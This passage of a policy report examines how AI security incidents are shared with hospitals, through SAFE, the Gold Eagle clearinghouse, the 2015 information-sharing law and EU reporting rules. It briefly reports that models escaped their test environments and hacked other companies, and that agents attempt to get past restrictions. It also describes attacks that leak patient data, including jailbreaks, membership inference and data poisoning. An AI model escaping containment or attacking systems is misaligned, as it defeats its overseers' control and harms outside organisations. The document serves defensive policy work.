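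The proposal defines the sector as organisations and industries whose "primary purpose" is developing, training, deploying and operating AI systems. A hospital's primary purpose is treating patients, so a hospital that trains its own models would fall outside the sector. An AI-ISAC built on this definition would leave out organisations that hold some of the most sensitive training data.

A small team of AI specialists that served all the existing ISACs might therefore be more useful to hospitals than a new membership body. Hospitals wouldn't have to pay a second fee or watch a second stream of alerts, and the specialists could deal with AI developers on everyone's behalf.

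### How experts ranked information sharing

Gekker and colleagues ranked improving the sharing of information and incidents second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness among AI security projects. A national strategy to deter foreign governments from stealing or sabotaging AI systems ranked first for importance.

They began by interviewing five of the 30 experts they had invited, which helped them draw up a list of 60 possible projects. Fourteen people from industry, government and civil society then met to add ideas and score each project's importance from 1 to 5. The final list had 68 projects. Seven more experts estimated how much effort each would take, and researchers counted the serious efforts already under way. The formula for cost-effectiveness was

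cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

Gekker and colleagues converted the importance scores from 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging them, to match the descriptions they had given the experts. If all 14 experts gave a project a 4, it would average 10. If two gave it a 5 and the other 12 gave it a 3, it would average about 15 and rank higher. A high rank can therefore reflect strong support from a few experts instead of broad agreement.

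The formula also assumes that every effort on a project does an equal share of the work, so a project with one existing effort scores half as much as it would with none. This assumption fits information sharing poorly, because a second group might be very valuable if it reached companies the first had left out, or it might split the membership and weaken both.

Several of the researchers disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security services. This conflict matters more for their recommendations on security testing and audits, which those companies could sell, than for their recommendation on sharing. The ranking is decent evidence that people in the field want more sharing, but it offers little evidence about which kind of centre would help a hospital. The 14 experts came from AI, cybersecurity, policy and national security, and the agenda mainly concerns the most advanced general-purpose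 models.

### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

Six months after Andersen spoke of avoiding a rival group, companies proposed one, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, which includes more than 120 organisations, published a draft plan for it on 4 August 2026. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat helped write the plan, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026).

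Organisations would confidentially report AI security incidents and near misses to SAFE. Analysts would look for common causes, and SAFE could publish tests and detection rules for everyone to use. Cybersecurity Dive reports the proposed deadlines:

- 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of data
- four business days to report an incident to the exchange
- 30 days to publish a preliminary report, subject to security and legal limits

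The plan followed incidents in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and hacked other companies, including Hugging Face. In *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Muncaster (2026) that near misses would be the most valuable reports. If an AI agent tries to get past a restriction and fails, nobody publishes the attempt, although other companies' agents may try the same thing and succeed. Krell also pointed out that in such cases there is often no patch to issue or vulnerability number to assign, much as with a diagnostic model that leaks its training data.

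The Linux Foundation compares SAFE to the system through which pilots confidentially report safety problems to NASA. Pilots have good reason to use that system, because NASA can't punish them and the aviation regulator waives penalties for many honest mistakes that they report promptly. SAFE can promise confidentiality but can't waive penalties, so a hospital that reported a leak of patient data could still face a regulator's fine or a lawsuit.

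The deadlines also suit a break-in better than a model that leaks its training data, because a break-in has a fairly clear moment of discovery. Evidence of a leak from a model builds up over many tests, and it is hard to say which test should start the reporting period. The Forum warns that deadlines which assume a finished analysis produce unreliable reports. SAFE could accept an early notice that gives only the model, its version and the suspected weakness, and the measured error rates later.

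OpenAI and Anthropic are not members of the alliance. Unless they take part anyway, SAFE would have broad membership but no direct reports from two of the leading developers. Both companies belong to the Forum, which has only six members.

### Hospitals that train their own models

Suppose Meta discovered that someone had poisoned the training data of a base model that hospitals had fine-tuned, and warned the Forum. The other five members could check their own systems, but they might not be able to pass the warning to hospitals, because that is not among the Forum's nine permitted uses. Meta could still warn its users directly, but it wouldn't know about every hospital that had downloaded the model.

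It would be just as hard to get warnings from hospitals to AI developers. If a hospital found that its model repeated patients' notes because of a flaw in the base model, it could tell Health-ISAC, which might alert other hospitals. But the developer might never hear of the flaw unless the hospital also reported it through a public route such as FLARE-AI. Some technology companies work with both hospitals and AI developers, but the staff who deal with cyber break-ins at hospitals aren't necessarily the ones who could fix a model.

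The Forum could close part of this gap fairly easily. It plans to try sharing information with companies outside its membership, starting with other developers of advanced AI. It could add Health-ISAC and send it short warnings that give only the affected model, the versions and what to do, leaving out the method of attack. Health-ISAC would need at least one person who understood the warnings, and hospitals would need to tell it which base models they use. It could then alert only the hospitals at risk. It would have to guard its list of the models each hospital uses, because an attacker who stole it would know which hospitals to target.

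## Gold Eagle: government coordination and legal protection

The Frontier Model Forum and Health-ISAC mostly warn their own members. A government can take reports from anyone and change the law so that companies risk less by sharing what they find. In the United States, the Gold Eagle clearinghouse collects reports of software vulnerabilities, many of which AI models now find. A 2015 law protects companies that share information about cyberattacks, although Congress has let it expire more than once.

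Neither was designed for a medical model that leaks its training data. Gold Eagle still matters to hospitals because the databases that hold patient records and the servers that run medical models depend on ordinary software.

### The June order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" and required it to consult CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Cyber Director, a White House official. AI companies and critical infrastructure operators can choose whether to take part.

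Under the order, the clearinghouse coordinates the search for vulnerabilities so that companies don't all scan the same program. It also confirms that the vulnerabilities are real, decides which ones to fix first and helps distribute the patches.

The order also directs CISA to help small operators, such as rural hospitals, get security tools. These tools could include "covered frontier models", the order's term for AI models that the NSA judges to have advanced hacking abilities. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order doesn't authorise the government to require this.

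The White House launched the Gold Eagle clearinghouse on 14 July, 12 days after the order's deadline. The White House (2026) said the clearinghouse uses the government's "existing authorities and resources", which suggests it came with no new powers or money. Officials declined to identify the companies involved, according to Egypt Independent's *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (2026), a CNN report. Anthropic was expected to join, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

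### How a finding reaches the people who can fix it

In August, CISA and the Treasury released a tool that sorts incoming reports, as Jamison (2026), in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, describes. It feeds VINCE, the case-handling system that also receives reports from FLARE-AI. A finding should move through the system like this:

1. A company uses an AI model to search a program for vulnerabilities and sends in what it finds.
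2. Gold Eagle helps staff check that the reports are valid and remove duplicates.
3. Each report that meets CISA's requirements for coordinated disclosure opens a case in VINCE.
4. Engineers from government and industry decide which cases are most urgent and work on fixes.
5. The supplier releases a patch, and the organisations that use the program install it.

The law firm Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* gives a different order, in which reports arrive through VINCE and then go to Gold Eagle. But CISA tells people to keep using VINCE for traditional reports, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a guide by the law firm Wiley, so Gold Eagle is probably a separate channel for large numbers of AI findings. The details may have changed again in November, when CISA moved its cases to VINCE-NT.

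Removing duplicates could save a lot of work. Suppose five companies each find 100 vulnerabilities in the same free software library. All five find the same 60, and each finds another 40 that the others miss. The volunteers who maintain the library would receive 500 reports about 260 vulnerabilities, so nearly half of their reading would be wasted.

### Ordinary software and leaky models

Gold Eagle's process ends with a patch, which is why it suits some of a hospital's problems much better than others.

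| Problem at a hospital | Would Gold Eagle help? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in the program that stores patient records | Yes | The supplier can write a patch |
| A flaw in the server software that runs a medical model | Yes | The supplier can patch the server without changing the model |
| A model that reveals who was in its training data | Probably not | The supplier has to retrain the model or restrict its answers |
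| Poisoned records in a training set | Probably not | The software works correctly, but the data is false |
| A worker who pastes records into a chatbot | No | The software has no flaw to fix |

Even the early steps would be difficult for a model that leaks patient data, since engineers may need patient records to check the report. Removing duplicate reports could also go wrong, because two hospitals' models might have the same weakness but expose different patients' data.

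The first two rows still cover much of the danger, because break-ins to ordinary systems have caused the biggest known losses of patient data and can also expose the model file.

Finding flaws faster won't help a hospital that doesn't install the patches. In August 2026, CISA, the FBI and other agencies warned about Gunra, a ransomware operation that targets health care and utilities. It broke into systems through two vulnerabilities that suppliers had already patched, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a weekly bulletin from Disclose.io.

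### Too many flaws and too few people

*Policy Pulse* also reports that Microsoft's August update alone covered 398 vulnerabilities. A technician who spent ten minutes working out whether each one affected the hospital would need about 66 hours. The hospital can install many of the fixes together, but someone may have to check that a scanner or an infusion pump still works afterwards.

Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, called for "ruthless prioritization" at a security conference that month. If Gold Eagle could reliably tell the technician which ten of the 398 flaws attackers were most likely to use, it would be worth having even if it never found a new one. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought Gold Eagle could help with this kind of prioritization.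 *White House bets on AI clearinghouse to close gap* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that analysts also quickly questioned whether anyone would fix the flaws, rather than whether Gold Eagle could find more.

Bob Costello, CISA's former chief information officer, makes the best case for the project in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*. AI now finds flaws faster than people can sort them by hand, and small operators can't do the work themselves. A shared system could give them the same information a large company has. That would help a rural hospital with one technician, provided the information arrived as a short list.

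Gold Eagle's management is less convincing. At launch, the administration had not specified who would run it from day to day. SC Media describes it as coordinating companies without directing them to fix anything. By September, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* listed the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War as joint managers, which still left it unclear whom a hospital should contact. The White House then announced an AI task force whose public plans left out CISA. In late November, Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026) reported that the White House was reorganising its cyber operations after a change of leadership.

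Gold Eagle also depends on agencies that have lost staff and money. Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies share information about attacks, says CISA is issuing fewer alerts because of those losses. He adds in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that the standards agency NIST now provides context for only some of the vulnerabilities it records. CISA's team was already handling 360 to 400 cases at a time in August.

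### Guarding the list of unfixed flaws

A collection of unfixed vulnerabilities in widely used software would be worth stealing, and the government hasn't explained how it will protect one. *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, lists among the open questions how long findings will stay among the participants and whether a software company that learns of a flaw may tell its own customers. A hospital outside the programme would want a shorter period of secrecy than a supplier still writing a patch would.

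In November, the Treasury's financial crimes office, FinCEN, disclosed that someone had gained unauthorised access to some of its systems. Investigators had found no sign that the intruder reached FinCEN's two main databases, according to *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident* (Greig, 2026). Nobody has reported a connection with Gold Eagle. But the Treasury leads the clearinghouse, so companies have some reason to ask how well it protects confidential information before they share theirs.

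Companies may also worry about the legal consequences. Shane Barney, a former government security chief, told GovCIO Media & Research that they may hesitate to report a vulnerability that has no fix yet. He wants better legal protection for those that report one.

The White House announced in July that Gold Eagle had already begun receiving and ranking vulnerabilities. By early December, the government had apparently not published how many Gold Eagle had received or how many had led to patches. The most useful figure for a hospital would be the time from a report to an installed patch. Without that figure, neither Costello nor the sceptics can cite results.

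### What the 2015 law protects

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 partly addresses Barney's worry. It covers two kinds of information that companies share with the government or each other. *Cyber threat indicators* describe an attack or a vulnerability, such as the address of a server that sends malicious emails. *Defensive measures* are ways to detect or stop an attack, such as a rule that blocks that server.

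Before sharing an indicator, a company has to remove any personal information it knows is not directly related to the threat. A hospital passing on a malicious email should keep the sender's address and the attachment's fingerprint, but delete the name of the patient mentioned in the text.

In return, the law protects the company from lawsuits over the sharing. Competitors can also cooperate on security without breaking antitrust law. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* adds that the law provides confidentiality and some protection from regulators. If a company isn't sure the law covers what it wants to share, the guide suggests looking for similar protection in the contract terms for joining a programme.

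The law protects sharing information but doesn't excuse whatever went wrong beforehand. Assuming the law applied, if a hospital told Health-ISAC that its model had leaked patient data, nobody could sue the hospital for giving the warning. The patients could still sue over the leak, and the hospital would still have to follow health privacy law.

### Whether a leaking model fits the definitions

CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* explains that US law defines a security vulnerability as "any attribute of hardware, software, process, or procedure" that could help to defeat a security control. A model is software, so any dispute over whether a flaw in one qualifies would mostly be about what counts as a security control and whether the attack defeats it.

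Developers might train a language model to refuse requests for patients' notes. Someone who finds a prompt that gets past the refusal has defeated a security control, and the definition fits easily.

Membership inference is harder to fit under the legal protection. The attacker sends the model an ordinary scan and receives an ordinary answer, so no control on the model has failed. A hospital could argue that the relevant controls are de-identification and the access rules on its database, and that the attack bypasses both. That argument is reasonable, but a court might not accept it.

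Daniel told Roll Call that the existing definitions could cover much of what companies need to share about AI. He would still like Congress to update them, for example to include distillation attacks, which use a model's answers to copy it. Hospitals would similarly benefit if the definitions explicitly covered models that reveal their training data.

The duty to remove personal information is also harder to meet, because a leaking model may contain information about patients, which a malicious file normally doesn't. If the hospital sent the model as evidence, it could disclose the information it was trying to protect. It would do better to send test code and error rates without any patient records, as the researcher did in the addiction-clinic example. Advice to use risk bands might count as a defensive measure.

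Another channel is the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, CISA's partnership with companies and foreign governments. In January 2025, CISA released a voluntary playbook for partners on sharing information about incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems. It explains what protections apply and what CISA will do with the information. A hospital with a leaking model could probably use this channel more easily than Gold Eagle, since a patch doesn't have to exist. But the hospital would first have to become a partner, and the playbook can't add legal protections that the 2015 law lacks.

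### A law that keeps expiring

The 2015 law expired at the end of September 2025, when its ten-year term ended. Congress has since revived it through short extensions attached to spending bills. A stopgap spending bill in September 2026 moved the expiry date to 11 December, according to *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

Accounts differ on how often the law has lapsed. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) counts two lapses, while *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) refers to "a handful". A company that shares information during a lapse can't be sure that it is protected. One bill would have restored protection retroactively for the first lapse.

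Few people in Congress openly oppose the law. The main obstacle to renewing it has been Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the Senate committee responsible for it. Paul will support a long renewal only with an amendment that stops officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused him of confusing the law with CISA, an agency with the same initials. Paul criticises the agency for its past efforts to influence what people could post online. Peters has proposed two bills that would renew the law until 2035.

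DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* that 35 industry groups urged Congress in November to extend the protections. On 8 December, the House introduced a spending bill that would keep the government open until 19 March and extend the law again. Congress had not yet passed it, so the law was still due to expire three days later. A longer renewal may be easier next year, when the Democrats take control of the Senate and Maggie Hassan, who has co-sponsored one of Peters' bills, is expected to lead the committee.

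The uncertainty may have done less damage than the industry groups fear. Daniel hasn't seen much change among organisations that already share information, though he thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged new ones from starting. Hospitals that want to report leaking models would mostly be new to sharing information, so they might wait.

### Announcing a danger without revealing the method

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers found them separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

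The two companies did not identify the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They did tell people to switch to NIST's post-quantum standards, newer forms of encryption that are based on different mathematics and were chosen to resist future quantum computers. Both companies now plan to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027, several years sooner than they had intended.

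Withholding the method makes sense here because a hospital can replace its encryption without knowing how the old kind fails. If the companies had published the method, attackers could have used it immediately, while most hospitals would have needed years to switch.

But because the hospital doesn't know which algorithms are affected, it can't tell whether to start with its patient portal, its links to laboratories or its backups. Delay also matters more for health records than for most data. Someone can copy encrypted records today and decrypt them once they work out the method. If the switch takes three years, anything sensitive the hospital sends in that time could be exposed decades later, when many of the patients are still alive.

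The companies don't expect the secret to last forever. In their statement, they point out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research, and cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate work won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Secrecy therefore gives organisations more time, but this helps only those that start switching now. A small hospital can't switch alone, because it depends on its software and device suppliers.

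The warning also caused confusion. On 2 December, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The same day, the NSA and two other agencies found no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both statements could be true if the danger is serious but not yet close, but outsiders couldn't tell without technical details. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the conflicting warnings unsettled financial markets. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took the later joint statement as a strong sign that no collapse was imminent. A single agreed statement on the first day would have spared the public three days of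 guessing without giving attackers any more help.

There is also a question of who should decide. The Rupture Brief objects that only two companies and the officials they consult now know where the internet's cryptography fails. The agencies consulted include the NSA, which also gathers intelligence by breaking codes and so could benefit if other countries kept using the weak algorithms. The NSA has publicly called for an immediate switch away from them, which is some evidence that it has put defence first. An independent group of cryptographers with access to the findings could check this without publishing anything.

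If the same approach were used for a leaking medical model, the warning would also have to identify the model and its version, as in the addiction-clinic example, because no standard replacement exists. Those details would help attackers find the model.

### Compulsory reporting in the European Union

The United States mostly relies on companies to share information about vulnerabilities voluntarily. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report vulnerabilities in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. *Policy Pulse* gives the deadlines as 24 hours for an early warning, 72 hours for a fuller notification and 14 days for a final report.

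Compulsory reporting removes the advantage a company gains by keeping quiet while its competitors share. A supplier can't delay a report until it has better legal protection, or withhold one to avoid embarrassment. But the authorities who collect these reports have to guard a list of flaws that attackers are already using.

The duty would seldom apply to a model that leaks its training data. It begins when someone exploits the flaw, and measuring a leak in a laboratory doesn't show that anyone has. Membership inference can also look exactly like normal use, so the supplier may never discover a real attack. The EU regulates medical devices under separate laws, so a hospital can't assume that these deadlines apply to a diagnostic model sold as a device.

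A hospital could put a similar deadline in its contract with the supplier. The period should start when the supplier has good evidence of a leak, whether or not it knows of an attacker.
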